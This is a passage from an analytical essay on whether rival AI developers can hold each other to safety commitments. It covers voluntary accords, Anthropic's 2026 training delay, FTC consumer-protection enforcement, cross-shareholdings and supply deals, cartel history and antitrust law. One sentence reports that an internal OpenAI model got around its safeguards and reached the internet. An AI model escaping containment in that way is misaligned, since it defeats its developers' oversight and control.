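- an internal team that checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

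The Accord has obvious loopholes. It creates no legal requirement and leaves open whether the measures should ever become law. It covers whether controls exist, not how well they work, so a company could have all four layers and still release a dangerous model. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, observed that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing. A promise to continue current practice is easy to make, though it may still stop a company from weakening its practices later.

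Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the signatories' allies and critics drew different conclusions from it. Amodei said it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Companies may gain from a pledge whether or not they keep it if officials treat it as a substitute for law, but they have a reason to keep it if officials expect to write a law should it fail.

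### Anthropic's delay as a test of leading by example

Amodei argues for promising more than others do by describing a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then spreads them. He describes telling recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they had turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. In the model, this is a reward from outsiders that makes caution worthwhile even when the rival's response does not.

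The argument has some historical support. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months, and every signatory to the Seoul commitments then agreed to publish one. But companies can also copy each other's exceptions. By early 2026, all three had made some of their precautions depend on what competitors did.

Amodei admits that being ahead helps a company raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the "top" Anthropic has in mind is far from safe enough. He also suspects that some applicants name whatever practice they think will get them hired, which would give competitors a false idea of what attracts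 talent.

Anthropic put the strategy to a harder test on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

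Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) says the wait is meant to prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as it is ready.

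Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated its effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. The delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is probably slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The waiting periods would have a larger effect, as long as companies kept to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

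| Waiting period | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until nearly all white-collar work is automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The longer wait also depends on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

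If Lifland is right, the training delay was a smaller sacrifice than six weeks suggests, and so weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Moving 100 specialists and holding back releases were probably larger sacrifices. A race to the top requires that investors not punish restraint, and they did not seem to do so here. Anthropic's shares, listed since 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although one day's price can move for many reasons. The rise also means that rivals cannot take the announcement as proof that Anthropic accepted a loss.

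Competitors have so far responded mostly with statements. Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a matching delay or waiting period. Five days is too short to conclude that the example has failed, and OpenAI had already slowed down for its own reasons. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Walker reported that it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month after poor safety results.

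A less demanding promise spread faster. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman took only a day to match Anthropic's September pledge on embedded evaluators. OpenAI's later agreements, however, fell short of that pledge. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's November essay credits OpenAI with having assessed the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. These cases fit a race to the top in practices that demand little or that a company already has reason to adopt. They are not yet evidence that a company will accept delays because a rival did.

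A better test will come in January. If Anthropic extends its delay while a competitor releases a stronger model, everyone will see what Anthropic lost by waiting. If it resumes on schedule, rivals will want to know what safety goal it met, and Anthropic has left that decision to itself.

### When consumer law makes a promise enforceable

A company that breaks a public promise may face regulatory action as well as bad publicity. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice can be unfair even without a false statement if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

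American privacy law developed largely in this way. Few companies had to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against some that published one and ignored it. Such cases usually end in a settlement that binds the company for years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier settlement about its privacy promises.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that falsely told customers it tested every model before release. It applies less well to a promise between rivals. A business that buys access to a model may never have heard of the Seoul commitments, so the FTC would struggle to show that they influenced its choice. Phrases like "we aim to" are hard to prove false, and a company that sincerely planned to pause and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. But in 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway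 Learning, an educational publisher, for applying a rewritten privacy policy to data it had already collected. By analogy, an AI company could weaken its promises to future customers with less legal risk than its promises to customers who had already relied on them.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency sent each company 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could look for deception by comparing the marketing with the incident records. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched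 its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a broken promise. The agency's motives are also in dispute. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that keep smaller competitors out. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. If companies believe officials choose targets for political reasons, they will doubt that keeping their promises protects them.

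In September a public interest group also used consumer law, suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and alleging an unfair business practice. California law makes developers' promises binding more directly. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may change the framework, but must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days.

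Enforcement of this kind also encourages companies to make vaguer promises, because that is an easier way to avoid legal trouble than keeping precise ones. Rivals need precise promises, because they can respond only to a breach that they can recognise. California's law limits this vagueness by requiring a framework on specified subjects, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds. A law that set minimum terms for everyone would leave less room for vagueness and would not penalise the company that had promised most.

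## Investments, supply deals and other business ties between rivals

Frontier developers buy computing power from each other, own shares in each other and sell each other's models. A developer can't replace its main supplier of computing power as quickly as it can rewrite a promise. A company that breaks a safety agreement with a business partner therefore risks losing that business, as well as prompting the partner to be less cautious.

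### When one agreement supports another

Two companies that deal with each other in several markets can punish bad conduct in one by withdrawing cooperation in another. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when this makes cooperation easier. The paper studies firms that keep prices high, but the same reasoning applies to rivals that keep up their safety tests.

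Suppose two developers face the usual safety dilemma and also supply each other with computing power. A company that breaks the supply agreement gains 1 point once and loses 3 points in every later round. If G is the gain from cheating once and L the loss in each later round, cooperation holds when δ is at least G / (G + L). At a δ of 0.4, the two agreements look like this:

| Agreement | Gain from cheating (G) | Loss per later round (L) | Value of all later losses | Threshold for δ |
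|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Supply alone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Both, linked | 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 0.375 |

The safety agreement fails on its own, but a company that breaches the supply agreement loses one point more than it gains. If each company treats a breach of either agreement as a breach of both, a cheater's best option is to break both at once. It would then gain 3 points and lose 3.33, so both agreements hold.

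Linking adds nothing when the markets are identical, because a second copy of the safety dilemma doubles both the gain and the loss and leaves the threshold at 0.5. Neubauer (1999) describes the mechanism as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to another, and identical markets have no difference in slack. Giancarlo Spagnolo found an exception in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*. Linking always helps, even between identical markets, if each extra dollar matters less to a company the more it already earns, because losing money everywhere at once then hurts more than the separate losses added together.

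Linking the agreements can also cause one to fail that would have held alone. At a δ of 0.3, the supply agreement holds by itself but the linked pair does not, so companies that insisted on the link would lose both.

Linking the safety agreement to the supply agreement is more valuable when detection is slow. If a safety breach takes two rounds to discover, the threshold for the safety agreement alone is 0.71, and the link lowers it to about 0.57. A supply relationship can therefore offset some of the delay in discovering skipped tests, but it cannot make up for a failure to discover them at all.

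### Pledges and shareholdings

A company can also reassure a rival by placing something valuable in the rival's hands. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared such pledges to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. If a cheater forfeits an asset worth H, cooperation requires

T − R ≤ (R − P)δ / (1 − δ) + H

At a δ of 0.4, a pledge worth 0.67 points is enough to save the safety agreement. A pledge worth 2 points works even in a known last round, if the holder can still seize it. But the holder may be tempted to invent a breach and keep the asset. Williamson advised pledging something that the giver values but the holder has little use for.

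Large, specialised investments can support cooperation, as when a company builds a data centre around a partner's chips and so ties itself to that partner. Williamson pointed out that companies also use such investments to threaten rivals, investing alone to seize an advantage before the others can. A data centre built to outgrow every competitor, for example, makes the race more intense.

Shareholdings work on the gain from cheating itself. If a developer owns a fraction e of its rival's profits, it loses part of whatever it takes from that rival. With the usual payoffs, its gain from cheating falls from 2 to 2 − 3e, and its loss in each later round rises from 2 to 2 + 2e. The threshold becomes

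δ ≥ (2 − 3e) / (4 − e)

A 14 per cent stake lowers the shareholder's threshold from 0.5 to 0.41. The rival's threshold stays at 0.5 unless it holds shares in return, so a one-way stake restrains only the shareholder.

A large stake can also remove a shareholder's incentive to retaliate when the rival cheats. With a stake of e, the shareholder gets 5e points from its shares if it stays careful and 1 + e if it retaliates. The rival knows that above a stake of 25 per cent, the shareholder earns more by letting it cheat.

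### Evidence from airlines and telephones

Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, compared fares over time and across the 1,000 largest routes between American cities. Fares were significantly higher where the competing airlines also met on many other routes. People in the industry also said that an airline avoids aggressive pricing on one route because its competitors could respond on others. A later study by Federico Ciliberto and Jonathan Williams, *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, found that airlines with little contact did not cooperate on fares, while those that shared many routes coordinated almost perfectly. Airlines choose their routes, so some of this pattern may reflect other similarities between companies that serve the same cities.

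The American mobile telephone industry was more like AI development, because competitors owned parts of each other's operations. The government licensed only two mobile companies in each area, and the same companies met in many areas, sometimes as rivals and sometimes as co-owners. Parker and Roller, in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, found that both repeated contact and shared ownership helped explain why prices were above the competitive level.

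Economists disagree about the effects of common ownership, a looser tie in which the same investment funds hold shares in several competitors. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu published a study of US air fares from 2001 to 2014. They measured common ownership with an index that combines each airline's share of a route with the overlap between the airlines' shareholders, and estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent on the average route. To test whether the relationship was causal, they also used the 2009 merger of two large asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to air travel.

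Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the question in 2022 and concluded that the correlation came from the market shares in the index, not from the ownership. This objection is serious because fares and market shares affect each other whoever owns the airlines. An earlier study by Pauline Kennedy and colleagues also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. It is unclear how a fund that owns a few per cent of each airline would influence the fare on a single route.

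That doubt matters less for AI, where some of the shareholders are competitors themselves. Google's managers can consider its stake in Anthropic when deciding how carefully to release Google's own models, even if they have no influence over Anthropic. But these studies all measured prices, which a competitor can check within hours. None shows that business ties make companies more careful about something their rivals cannot easily see.

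### Who owns and supplies whom

A January 2025 FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covers investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. In return, the three investors, which also build AI models, received shares, some of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclusive treatment. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services.

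The sums have since grown. By November 2026, companies had signed contracts for $1.57 trillion of AI computing power, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI accounted for $730.4 billion, including $250 billion promised to Microsoft, and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Amazon supplies both developers under contracts worth $248 billion.

Anthropic's ties are the best documented because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies are projected to hold after the offering. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the cloud capacity. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX,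 the parent of xAI, on terms described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

| Supplier and competitor | Projected stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic pays for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | 14.7% | At least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Smaller investor | At least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | None reported | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

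Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. These sales brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic described the three companies as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Google has also guaranteed other companies' rent. 智通财经 (2026) reported in *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* that Google would cover the lease payments on five American data centres built for Anthropic if their operator, Fluidstack, failed to pay. By July, Google's guarantees of this kind had reached $44 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*. Google will pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing power until June 2029. SpaceX therefore has two of xAI's main competitors as customers.

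Outsiders see only part of this network. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings from the same year and counted eighteen ties, only four of which both sides had named.

Developers also govern some technical standards together. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. That December, Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Work on the protocol brings engineers at competing companies into regular contact, but the companies can't easily use it to punish each other. Anyone can use the protocol, so they can't exclude a careless developer, and a company that abandoned it would mostly inconvenience its own customers.

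### Whether the ties have affected safety

As part of their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft disputed this at first but later confirmed it. The partnership continued, and Microsoft is not known to have faced any penalty. Billions of dollars of shared business gave both companies a reason to create the board, but also to avoid falling out when its rules were broken.

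In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models in a commercial dispute, alleging that OpenAI's engineers had broken the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, and later that month the two companies published their tests of each other's models. Keeping safety work separate from the dispute protected it, but also meant that neither company was using its commercial ties to enforce good conduct on safety.

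There appears to be no public case of a supplier or shareholder withholding computing power or money because a developer was careless. The contracts make this difficult. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, but a supplier that rushes out its own AI model has not broken a contract to provide computers. Either side can leave the SpaceX agreement in 90 days for any reason, which makes it easier to use as a threat but also means it ties the companies together less firmly. *Musk Says Anthropic's SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term. The S-1 Disagrees* points out that Musk has described the agreement as short-term, although the payments in SpaceX's filing run for three years. A contract that nobody can cancel keeps the parties together but gives them nothing to withdraw. To support a safety agreement, a contract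 would have to run for years and let a partner leave early if an independent evaluator found a specified breach.

Shareholders cannot easily pressure Anthropic either. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by Anthropic's founders controls 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

The ties may help more with detecting breaches of an agreement between rivals. FTC staff found that cloud companies could obtain information about their partners' models, development methods, finances and future computing needs, and that some partnership agreements allowed the partners to place engineers in each other's companies. A supplier is well placed to notice an unusually large training run, which rivals would need to know about if they had agreed to limit such runs. But the staff were concerned that a cloud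 company could use what it learned from a partner to build competing products, and a developer that shares this concern has reason to show its supplier as little as possible.

### Dependence and pressure to grow

Fixed payments make it more expensive for a developer to delay a model. If Anthropic delays one, it may lose revenue, but its minimum payments stay the same. Its purchase and lease commitments came to $895.4 billion in early November, including $213.8 billion subject to cancellation rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). The total is about twenty times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. The payments are spread over many years and fall due only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so Anthropic could afford a six-week delay, but a pause of a year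 or two would be much harder to afford.

Growth has made such commitments bearable so far. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue to 55 per cent of it within a year, because revenue grew faster than the capacity it had booked. Some of its funding depends directly on further growth. Google can tie $30 billion of financing to revenue targets that Anthropic has kept confidential, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). In the model, these terms lower S, the payoff for being careful alone, and raise T, the payoff for being careless while a rival is careful.

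In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that the only step it would take alone was to admit embedded evaluators. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A month later, Anthropic announced its own training delay, so it was willing to do somewhat more alone than Mowshowitz had inferred.

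Suppliers have mixed interests too. Amazon would suffer from a disaster at either of its two large customers, so it has a reason to want both to be careful. But it sells more computing power when they race. A slowdown by both would reduce Amazon's sales without lowering its own bills, so it is unlikely to hold them to a slower pace.

A company that depends on a rival is also vulnerable. SpaceX could give notice just as Anthropic needed the computing capacity for a new model, even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. Anthropic reduces that risk by using several suppliers and chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. Each additional supplier reduces the pressure that any one of them can apply, which also makes each tie less useful for enforcing an agreement.

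### Sharing the winnings

Existing ties mostly concern ordinary income, which matters little compared with the prize, W, that a developer might expect for winning the race. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on profits above that. The promise costs almost nothing today, because few people expect to make such profits.

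The effect on a race depends on who receives the money. In the earlier case with a δ of 0.9 and a prize of 1,600 points, cooperation fails once cheating raises a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the winner gives a quarter of the prize to the public, winning is worth 1,200 points and the limit rises to 1.3 percentage points. If the winner gives that quarter to the loser instead, the difference between winning and losing falls to 800 points and the limit rises to 2 percentage points. Paying the rival reduces that difference by twice as much because it raises the loser's payoff as well as lowering the winner's. The illustrative schedule is weaker than either, since a company whose profits reached a tenth of world output would owe about 18 per cent of them.

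In 2021, Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack added a windfall clause, a commitment to share very large profits, to a model of an AI race. They found that companies would benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, more often when the race was more dangerous, and that companies rarely wanted to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The result assumes that the winner pays what it owes. A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse, and its shareholders would have a strong incentive to encourage it to do so.

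In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap in its restructuring of October 2025, when large returns had become much more plausible, and gave the non-profit an ordinary shareholding instead. OpenAI's charter also pledges to assist a rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. This would mean sharing the work as well as the benefits, but OpenAI decides whether to do it.

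Developers could make profit-sharing harder to undo by exchanging shares now. Each would own part of the other before anyone knew who was ahead, so neither would have to trust the winner to pay. Two equal companies that each held 20 per cent of the other would have a threshold of 0.37 instead of 0.5, and each would still gain from retaliating if the other cheated. The exchange would also give each company a reason to compete less on price, so it would need approval from competition authorities.

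## Cartels and the limits set by antitrust law

Competition authorities are wary of ties between rivals because price-fixing cartels depend on such ties. No court will enforce an agreement to keep prices high, so a cartel's members keep to it only if each expects the others to notice cheating and respond. Members meet regularly, exchange sales figures, set up trade associations and sometimes trade with each other. AI developers might use similar ties to hold each other to a standard of caution. Cartels provide the largest body of evidence from real industries on how rivals cooperate without court enforcement.

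### How long cartels last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for more than a decade. Disputes over how to divide the gains, the entry of new competitors, and failure to agree on how to adjust to changing conditions were more common problems than secret cheating. Bargaining disputes affected nearly every cartel in the case studies and ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes.

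In 2011 Levenstein and Suslow published a statistical study of 81 international cartels that authorities had caught. Cartels broke up sooner when their members had their own reasons to be impatient, which fits the role of the discount factor, δ. General interest rates made no clear difference. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities, contrary to what a simple trigger-strategy model predicts. This may be partly because cartels already in trouble have more cheats to punish. Cartels with a compensation scheme lasted longer.

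In the early 1990s, the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, reported their monthly sales to one member of their cartel. A company that sold more than its share in a year was supposed to buy from one that had sold less. AI developers could use a similar remedy without committing the same crime. For example, a developer that released a model before an agreed date might wait longer before releasing the next one, which would make up for the breach without other developers dropping their precautions.

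### The Sugar Institute

The most detailed account of a cartel's meetings is *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001), which draws on notes of the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute. Nearly all American cane sugar refiners joined the Institute when it began in the late 1920s. It had each refiner announce its prices openly and sell to everyone on those terms, and it banned many special arrangements, such as favours on freight or storage, that could hide a discount. The Institute did not fix prices or output, but because every refiner did business in the same way, the others could easily spot a secret price cut.

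The rules did not cover every case, so the refiners spent much of their time interpreting and amending them. A refiner planning something unusual could explain it in advance, so that the others would not mistake it for cheating. When someone accused a refiner of breaking the rules, the others usually investigated and heard its explanation before responding. Some accusations were wrong. Even when an accusation was right, the refiners tended to match the particular concession rather than start a general price war. In the basic model, the threat of punishment prevents all cheating, but some refiners did cheat, and the agreement survived because the others limited their response.

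The Supreme Court ended the arrangement in 1936, ruling that the refiners could not agree to stick to the prices they had announced.

### What carries over to safety agreements

Developers that want a safety agreement to last could follow the refiners by writing rules that make a breach easy to recognise, meeting often enough to update them, and investigating before retaliating. They can also expect to argue more about what each company gives up than about cheating. A fixed limit on training runs, for example, restricts the company with the most computing power more than it restricts the others.

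In other respects, cooperation is easier for cartels than for AI developers. A cartel's members collect the benefit of their restraint through higher prices, while much of the benefit of careful testing goes to the public, which lowers R, the model's reward for mutual cooperation, for developers. Cheating is also easier to detect in a cartel, because customers readily tell one seller about another's discount but cannot see that a developer has skipped a test. New competitors are a problem for both, because high prices attract new sellers and a slower pace among leading developers gives outsiders time to catch up.

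A legal safety agreement has a large advantage over a cartel because its members don't have to hide it. They can publish the terms, hire auditors and ask a regulator for help.

The cartel evidence also has a selection problem. Economists know about cartels that authorities caught and older ones that were legal and kept records. Cartels that fell apart before anyone noticed are probably missing, so the averages may overstate how long cooperation lasts.

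Antitrust authorities use the same theory to undermine cooperation between cartel members. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically spared the first company to confess to a cartel from prosecution, if the company meets certain conditions and no investigation is under way. This rewards a member for betraying the cartel, and each member knows that another could confess first.

### What American law forbids

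Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, chiefly those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants cannot argue that it did more good than harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

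The Department of Justice, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust suits, so one federal agency's approval does not remove the risk of being sued. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company that slows down alone does not violate it, and Felstead notes that courts have held that rivals who only watch and imitate each other have not made an agreement. Tit for tat between developers is therefore lawful as long as nobody promises anything. Making the arrangement explicit gives it the best chance of working but also exposes the developers to legal risk.

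Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public and courts were not to reconsider that for each industry. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction, though no court has yet said so.

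### Which forms of cooperation are risky

Joint testing is among the legally safer forms of cooperation. Companies that test each other's models still compete for customers, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones. Neither company appears to have said so, and a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the limit just as well.

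The antitrust risk of sharing information depends on its content. A rival learns little about a company's commercial plans from a warning about a jailbreak, but a great deal from release dates, prices and computing budgets, and courts may treat exchanging these as evidence of collusion. Yet developers that had agreed to slow down would need to check each other's release dates and computing use. Here too, they could send the figures to an independent evaluator instead of to rivals.

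Common standards are usually lawful, but companies have abused them. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit tried to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American fire safety code, saying it might give off toxic fumes in a fire. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. A standards body for AI would face the same suspicion of abuse if employees of its founding companies decided which rivals' models were safe enough.

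A coordinated slowdown carries the greatest legal risk because it resembles an agreement to limit output. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models, and all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

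| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

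Notice to rivals, verification and penalties for defection make a pause credible in game theory. Felstead points out that the same features would help to prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Rivals have also agreed to hold back technology for worse reasons. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the main American car makers, alleging that they had conspired for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. In that case antitrust law protected the public from an agreement to be less careful about pollution, so a broad exemption for agreements about the pace of technology could do harm as well as good.

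### European law

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, also bans agreements that restrict competition, but any agreement can in principle qualify for an exception. The parties must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause by every leading developer would have difficulty meeting the last condition. Joint research faces fewer obstacles, because a 2023 regulation exempts it within limits.

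In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The companies had the technology to do better and had discussed it at regular technical meetings. Daimler revealed the arrangement and escaped a fine. The case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement to hold back technology even if prices are not involved, though it did not forbid technical cooperation as such.

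The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Because the law sets a common minimum, developers do not need to agree on one among themselves, which avoids part of the antitrust problem.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

The question of a coordinated slowdown was hypothetical until September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), they argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly than competition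 would require gives customers less for their money.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof of intent.

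The case looks weak on the central question of whether there was an agreement. Several executives said they liked a proposal, which stated that some forms of coordination would need government support. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down because of an agreement, but OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own reasons to be cautious. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the talks that OpenAI confirmed having with Anthropic and Google, though press reports say these were about a standards body. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

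Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Suppose an agreement exposes each participant to an expected legal cost of c points a round for as long as it takes part. The threshold for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P − c)

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a legal cost of 1 point raises the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from 0.5 to 0.67. At 2 points, the agreement is worth no more to its members than mutual defection, so they cannot sustain it however patient they are. The risk of a lawsuit also makes public promises more dangerous, because an executive who publicly answers a rival's offer helps to create common knowledge but may also provide evidence for an antitrust complaint.

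### Whether legal fear has stopped anything

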